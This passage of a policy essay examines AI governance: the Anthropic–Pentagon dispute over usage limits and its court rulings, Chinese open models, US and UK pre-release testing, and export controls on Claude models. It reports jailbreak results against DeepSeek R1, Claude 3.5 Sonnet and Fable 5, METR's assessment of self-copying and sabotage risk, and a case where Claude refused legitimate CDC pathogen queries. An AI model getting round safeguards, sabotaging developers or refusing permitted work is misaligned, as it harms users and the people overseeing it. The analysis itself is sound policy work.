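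Commercial interest explains this openness better than the state's attitude to secrecy does. Free models attract developers abroad who might not trust a service run from China. Companies that are behind also have less to lose by giving their work away. Mosk cites a British government finding that the leading Chinese models perform about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, which fits a mainly commercial motive.

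Openness has helped outsiders check safety. When DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to *Nature*, reviewers asked for more information, and the version published in September 2025 included more detail on training data and safety. That month, an American government center reported that a common trick got an R1 model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The center belongs to a government that competes with China, but other researchers can download the model and repeat the test.

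A country can be unusually open about its AI models and still share little about its accidents. People who download open weights do not get the company's record of what went wrong during training, or of warnings that managers ignored. China's reporting rules might bring some of this information to a regulator, but releasing the weights does not make it public.

The state also appears to restrict AI researchers more than their models. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been asked to hand in their passports. This resembles the reasoning of the Corson panel, which worried more about laboratory visitors than about journals. An official who shares that view can let a company release its model for free and still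 restrict its engineers' travel.

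## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets limits on a model in military use

Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work, whereas American companies can decline military work or attach conditions to it. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on two conditions. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop these conditions, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defense contractors.

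Anthropic's lawsuits made public how safety checks change when a commercial model enters classified work. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27.

### From Claude to Claude Gov

The ordinary version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so it declines some requests. Monitoring software checks for harmful activity while people use the model, and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, which sets contract terms that prohibit certain uses of Claude.

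American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Its monitoring software scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores.

The usage policy was looser too, and by January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remained, but only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly observe whether anyone broke them.

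A government agency can have good reasons to use a less restricted model. In 2025 the CDC was using ordinary Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a model trained for the general public may treat such questions as a threat. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Before the military uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon must also test and approve.

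Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance let the company support classified projects, but it did not let safety staff see what users did with Claude.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In the fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

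On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. American agencies can, for example, buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read millions of these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

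The reliability argument is an engineering judgment, like an aircraft maker's limit on how much a plane can carry. The surveillance argument is partly technical, but it is mostly a view about what the law should forbid, and Anthropic has less claim to special expertise on that question.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential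 to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

### The sanctions and the memo behind them

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

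Michael had written a four-page memo to justify it the day before, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. This was wrong, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later dropped the claim.

The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Dugway's anthrax unit had a similar conflict of interest because it certified its own work. An intelligence official with no stake in the negotiations might have asked Anthropic's engineers whether the company could switch Claude off. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

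### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. One case was before Lin in San Francisco and the other was in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On March 26 Lin issued an injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation before her. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk, that designation barred contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains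 AI during a war.

Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the sanctions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government then had to show that it would have imposed them even without the speech.

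Some of the best evidence came from Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same usage limits had applied for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern. The government also changed its explanation, and by summer its lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could try to tamper with an update, and that only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart.

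Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the sanctions. The designation in her case relied on a 2011 law, which Congress passed after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive, as an article in Lawfare explains. Lin held that the law covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

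On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons, but the Pentagon kept negotiating and excluded Claude only when the talks broke down.

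The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts considered different actions under different laws. Lin considered a government-wide ban, a boycott and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The 2011 law concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, whereas the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one.

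The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon would have left Anthropic alone if the company had accepted the term. It does not show that a quiet refusal would have brought the same punishment, and the memo's complaints about the press suggest that a quiet refusal might not have. A contract dispute cannot explain why the housing finance regulator was ordered to stop using Claude, though it can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying it.

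Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

### Training as a security risk

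The D.C. Circuit's opinion matters for AI safety as well as for who may sell to the Pentagon, because Katsas counted Claude's training as part of the risk. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Katsas reasoned that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, so the Pentagon could not be sure it would work when needed.

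The evidence for this was thin. Lin described one such case, the CDC's, which involved ordinary Claude, not the version the military used. But the concern is reasonable, because nobody can list everything a model will refuse, and tests can miss a refusal that only an unusual situation would trigger. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

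Unpredictability is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude away from autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon cannot tell when a model will refuse an order, it cannot be sure when the model will attack the wrong target either. The judges treated a possible refusal as a security risk, but an attack on the wrong target could kill civilians or American soldiers.

The reasoning could also apply to other companies. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its military models to refuse fewer requests, or at least to explain the refusals to the Pentagon in detail. More explanation would be useful, but removing refusals would weaken the one layer of protection that still works after Anthropic hands over the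 model.

### Where the cases stand

The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the September ruling left it in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

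In California, Lin refused to delay her final order by even a week. The government had already appealed her March injunction, but the appeals court there paused that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If both decisions stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the government cannot enforce the wider ban or the boycott.

The government kept working with Anthropic during the lawsuits. In April, news reports said the NSA had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and White House officials discussed further collaboration with Amodei. The government had other ways to pressure the company, such as the export controls it used in June to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

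### The case for leaving it to elected officials

Unlike Anthropic, the president and Congress answer to voters for what the military does. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and if it permits something unwise, Congress should change it. A supplier should not add the missing limits through its terms of service.

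There is also a practical argument against letting each company set its own limits. The Pentagon buys AI from several companies, often inside products that other contractors build, so a commander would have to know which model ran in which tool and what its maker allowed. Phrases like "mass surveillance" have no settled definition, so the Pentagon and a company could disagree about their meaning during an operation. An army could not rely on calling a company for approval in combat, but Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

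The government also cited an Anthropic executive's conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, in which the executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless thought the episode had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

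Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic agreed with part of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he maintained that a supplier can still say what its product is fit for, and on autonomous weapons he had the stronger position, because Anthropic knows better than its customers how Claude fails. As far as the public record shows, the ban was also not delaying existing work. During the war with Iran, the military said people made the final decisions when it used AI, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced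 AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The government's argument is stronger in principle on surveillance, but it depends on someone outside the executive branch being able to tell what is lawful. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and government lawyers considered this legal. The public learned of the program from Edward Snowden in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" in classified work in practice accepts the government's reading of the law, which may be secret.

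Even the strongest version of the argument from democracy justifies only switching to another supplier. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch, and Amodei had offered to help.

### Project Maven and the terms other companies accepted

Google faced a similar choice in 2018, when it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

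Maven continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

By the time of the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth could say that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed that February to "all lawful use" of its models in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the sanctions.

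OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred them from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. After criticism from the public and its own staff, the company within days added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater".

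Amodei's criticism was too sweeping, and he was a competitor who had just lost the business. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, its staff can see and block more than Anthropic's staff could on Claude Gov. But OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends partly on Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also rewrite that policy, though OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed.

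Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April 2026 that permitted use of its models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement said the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Such a statement of intent is much weaker than a promise not to use the models for those purposes.

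Employees at these companies objected more than their leaders did. In February, hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and some filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. In Lin's court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over how quickly the company made its agreement. In April, shortly before the reported deal, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work.

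In 2018 employees had persuaded Google to leave Maven, but none of these protests stopped an agreement. Several companies now offered similar models, so a refusal would mostly have sent the work to a competitor. OpenAI's quick revision suggests that employees could still influence the terms.

### What safety staff can do without seeing the system

Once Claude Gov is running, Anthropic's safety staff know only what the customer chooses to tell them about its use, and they cannot stop work they think is dangerous. They have influence earlier, when they train the model and advise on whether to supply it.

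Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, it had received only positive feedback on Claude from its government customers. That feedback helped in the lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of safety. Users will not report a wrong answer they are satisfied with, and they may not be allowed to describe a serious failure they notice in a secret operation. If Claude Gov misread an intelligence report in a way that ordinary Claude also might, the engineers who could fix both models might never hear about it.

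Some of this would be easy to improve. The Pentagon could give Anthropic summary statistics from the risk scores without revealing any prompts. Safety staff could then see from a sudden rise in high scores that something had changed, though not whether the cause was misuse, a fault in the model or a legitimate operation. The Pentagon could also send developers descriptions of failures with the operational details removed.

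OpenAI says it will place its engineers with security clearances alongside military users, which would reveal more. But these engineers would need the customer's permission to access the work, and secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell about a violation. They might also come to see the mission as their own, which would help them work with the military users but could make them less willing to criticize.

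An inspector from outside the program would be better placed than the company to handle the most serious violations. The inspector could check whether the military was obeying the law without giving a private company a veto over its operations. No civilian agency appears to have the kind of power over an AI model in a classified military system that the CDC had over Dugway. The Pentagon's inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress can investigate, but they mostly do so after something has gone wrong, and they would need technical staff who understand how these models fail.

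## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments both employ specialists who test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often before the public can use them. Each government announced an "AI Safety Institute" within a civilian department in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. The British institute has published findings about named American models, while in 2026 the White House would not release the rules for the American government's tests.

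### The American testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that sets the government's encryption standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI test major new models before and after release. The agreements had no provision for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI still published some results, including those of joint tests with the British institute in late 2024 and a 2025 report on how readily DeepSeek's R1 complied with malicious requests.

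CAISI has no legal power over model releases. In 2026, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new presidential order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting White House advisers and other officials.

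Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days. The period ends when the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the company and the government choose together. The public may get the model much later, although summaries often describe the period as 30 days before release. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

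*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the NSA's role "a significant institutional choice." Under the 2026 order, the NSA makes the decision and NIST is one of the agencies that advise on the process, whereas with Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST made the decision and trusted the NSA's advice too much.

There is a reasonable case for this because two of Wallerstein's conditions for the cryptographers' voluntary review hold here: only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. But the NSA has no comparable experience with models that deceive their developers, and the order's benchmarks do not cover that danger.

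### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners working on computer defense. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

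According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow problem would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

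On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Anthropic also promised expanded early access, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research.

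In Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, a Commerce spokesman took credit for the department acting "in just two weeks". That is quick for export licensing, but foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get the models back.

The public learned about the government's tests mainly from the company being tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but if the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why Fable had to be withdrawn, unless officials knew something they had not disclosed. A published CAISI report could have cleared this up.

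### An export rule used as a recall

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" notice, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department often uses such notices for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

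Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits easily. An essay for the Harvard Law Review finds it odd that the department relied on a rule about a defined set of military intelligence users. It also questions whether the provider of an online model has exported anything, since a foreign customer sends questions and receives answers but never gets a copy of the model. Members of the House asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018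 act requires for emerging technologies.

Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to answer these questions. The act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual laws for challenging federal agencies, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Anthropic was already suing the government in a dispute over the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms for military use, and with its best models offline, it had strong reasons to negotiate.

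### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government restricted Anthropic's models. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. He accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

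*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly ignore what had just happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor much the same, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That description seems fair for June and July, when a company needed the government's agreement to release its model widely and had no formal decision to appeal.

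The framework that the June order required was ready by early August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that by September even the companies consulted were essentially working from memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies that were not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the process.

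The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published. There is still some reason to leave them out, since outsiders can test them themselves.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies over the secrecy, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

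On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Good audits could make it harder to overrule a company's safety staff, but outsiders will learn little from them unless someone publishes the results.

### Is a model speech?

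The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of any rule that requires permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of justifying a ban in court, and leave the final decision to a judge who can rule promptly. Judge Patel relied on similar requirements when she struck down the encryption export rules in Daniel Bernstein's case. The June 12 letter would probably fail these requirements because it took effect at once and set no date for a decision.

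Whether these requirements apply to AI models is unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Researchers publish weights to share their work, much as Bernstein wanted to publish source code, but nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code. The government can also argue that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than what anyone says.

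*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government somewhat. The Supreme Court gave considerable weight to the government's national security concerns and upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. In that case, though, Congress had passed a law specifically to address the problem.

No law clearly gives an agency the power to license AI models inside the United States. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The 2018 export act mentions emerging technologies, so the government has a decent argument for controlling AI exports, but a much weaker one for keeping a model from Americans. Open models would be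 even harder to control, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal rules on them.

A restriction that the government calls voluntary can still be unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and "thanked" them in advance for cooperating. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship because the distributors reasonably took the advice as a threat. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about GPT-5.6, but a company is unlikely to sue the government when it needs the government's goodwill for its next model.

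### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people expect or want the government to go further and make AI research itself secret. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies were failing to protect discoveries as important as nuclear secrets. He predicted that the most advanced work would move into secure government facilities. The same year, the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him they could classify areas of AI mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics.

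Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could classify what a private AI laboratory discovers with its own money. The presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The "born classified" rule and patent secrecy orders do not provide that authority either.

Such a law would face the same objection as the government's case against the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. When the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against it, and two justices in the majority wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm. The government might be able to prove this about instructions for attacking a power grid, but it would be much harder to prove about a more efficient way of training models, which both hospitals and armies could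 use.

The leading American companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so classification might not reduce publication much. It would affect safety checking more, because a company can show unpublished work to any evaluator it trusts but could show classified work only to people with security clearances. That would exclude many of the foreign researchers in the field.

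### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it has had close ties to the intelligence agencies from the start. It grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and with the defense ministry's research laboratory. People and information move between the institute and these security bodies, but civilian ministers remain in charge of the institute.

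In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. Critics worried that it would neglect bias and discrimination. The institute did not become noticeably more secretive after the change, however, and it has continued to study whether people can keep control of AI.

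The institute depends on companies' consent. Several agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models, and Britain has since signed legally non-binding memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. In a 2024 description of its approach, the institute said it would publish selected results but withhold commercial secrets and anything that could endanger national security. It also said that it was not a regulator and that companies were responsible for release decisions.

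Britain's AI Safety Institute was at first cautious about identifying the models it tested. In May 2024 it published results for five models under color names, so readers could not tell which company had made which, but it later began naming models. It has also published Inspect, its software for running tests, which other laboratories can use with their own questions.

In November 2024, the British and American institutes published a joint study of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the first reports to name a model. They reported that testers had got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They also warned that the testers had limited time and resources, so the results should not be treated as final.

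The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried, but that this was getting harder and had taken hours instead of minutes for one of the newer models.

This openness depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. By October it had withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British testers had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in its safeguards before Fable 5 came out. If the request had remained in force, Britain would have had to wait until a model was released to find out what it could do.

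### A private evaluator

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, also tests frontier models. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), it concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond its developers' control or sabotaging their work.

OpenAI had let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it trained the model. Part of METR's argument relied on those answers, which readers could not check. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before it came out.

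When an evaluator discloses such a condition, readers can at least take it into account. But a company with something to hide might refuse to share evidence or approve the report, and METR cannot compel it to.

### What needs to be secret

The tests need some secrecy to work. If a company knows the questions, it can train its model on them, and a good score will mean very little. A full account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. Companies are also more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the testers not to reveal its design to competitors. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government collection of such details would be a target for spies.

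These reasons apply to test questions, attack methods and trade secrets, but they do not explain why the American government keeps the rules secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A company might try to stay just below the threshold, but officials could move it, and companies cannot reliably follow rules they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept AI's important outputs on "institutional faith".

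Secret tests can also be wrong, and outsiders cannot find the mistakes the way they found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA's benchmark overestimates a weak model or misses a dangerous one, only its designers and people with clearance to check it will be able to notice.

The British institute has named companies' models and reported weak safeguards, and Anthropic still let it test Fable 5 before release. This weakens the argument that companies will not cooperate with a government that publishes its findings. But the institute may be leaving out findings that would embarrass a company and lose the institute its access. An annual count of the models it tested and the reports it withheld would help outsiders judge whether it does, without revealing any technique.

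### Who can delay a release

In the United States, the Commerce Department can delay a release by requiring an export license. In theory this restricts only foreigners' access, but a company that cannot check nationality has to withdraw its model from everyone. The White House can also ask a company to wait, but its only legal basis is the company's consent. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers but not veto their release, and CAISI can only advise.

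In Britain, no law gives the AI Security Institute or its minister power to hold back a model because of poor test results. The government has general powers over exports of sensitive technology, which might apply to a model built in London by Google DeepMind, but they were not designed for this purpose. Most of the models the institute tests come from American companies, so in practice it can only warn the developer and publish its findings.

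Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, which thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to explain publicly in June why it considered Fable 5 dangerous, and a judge could have asked CAISI what its tests showed.

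## Incident reports and whistleblowing at AI companies

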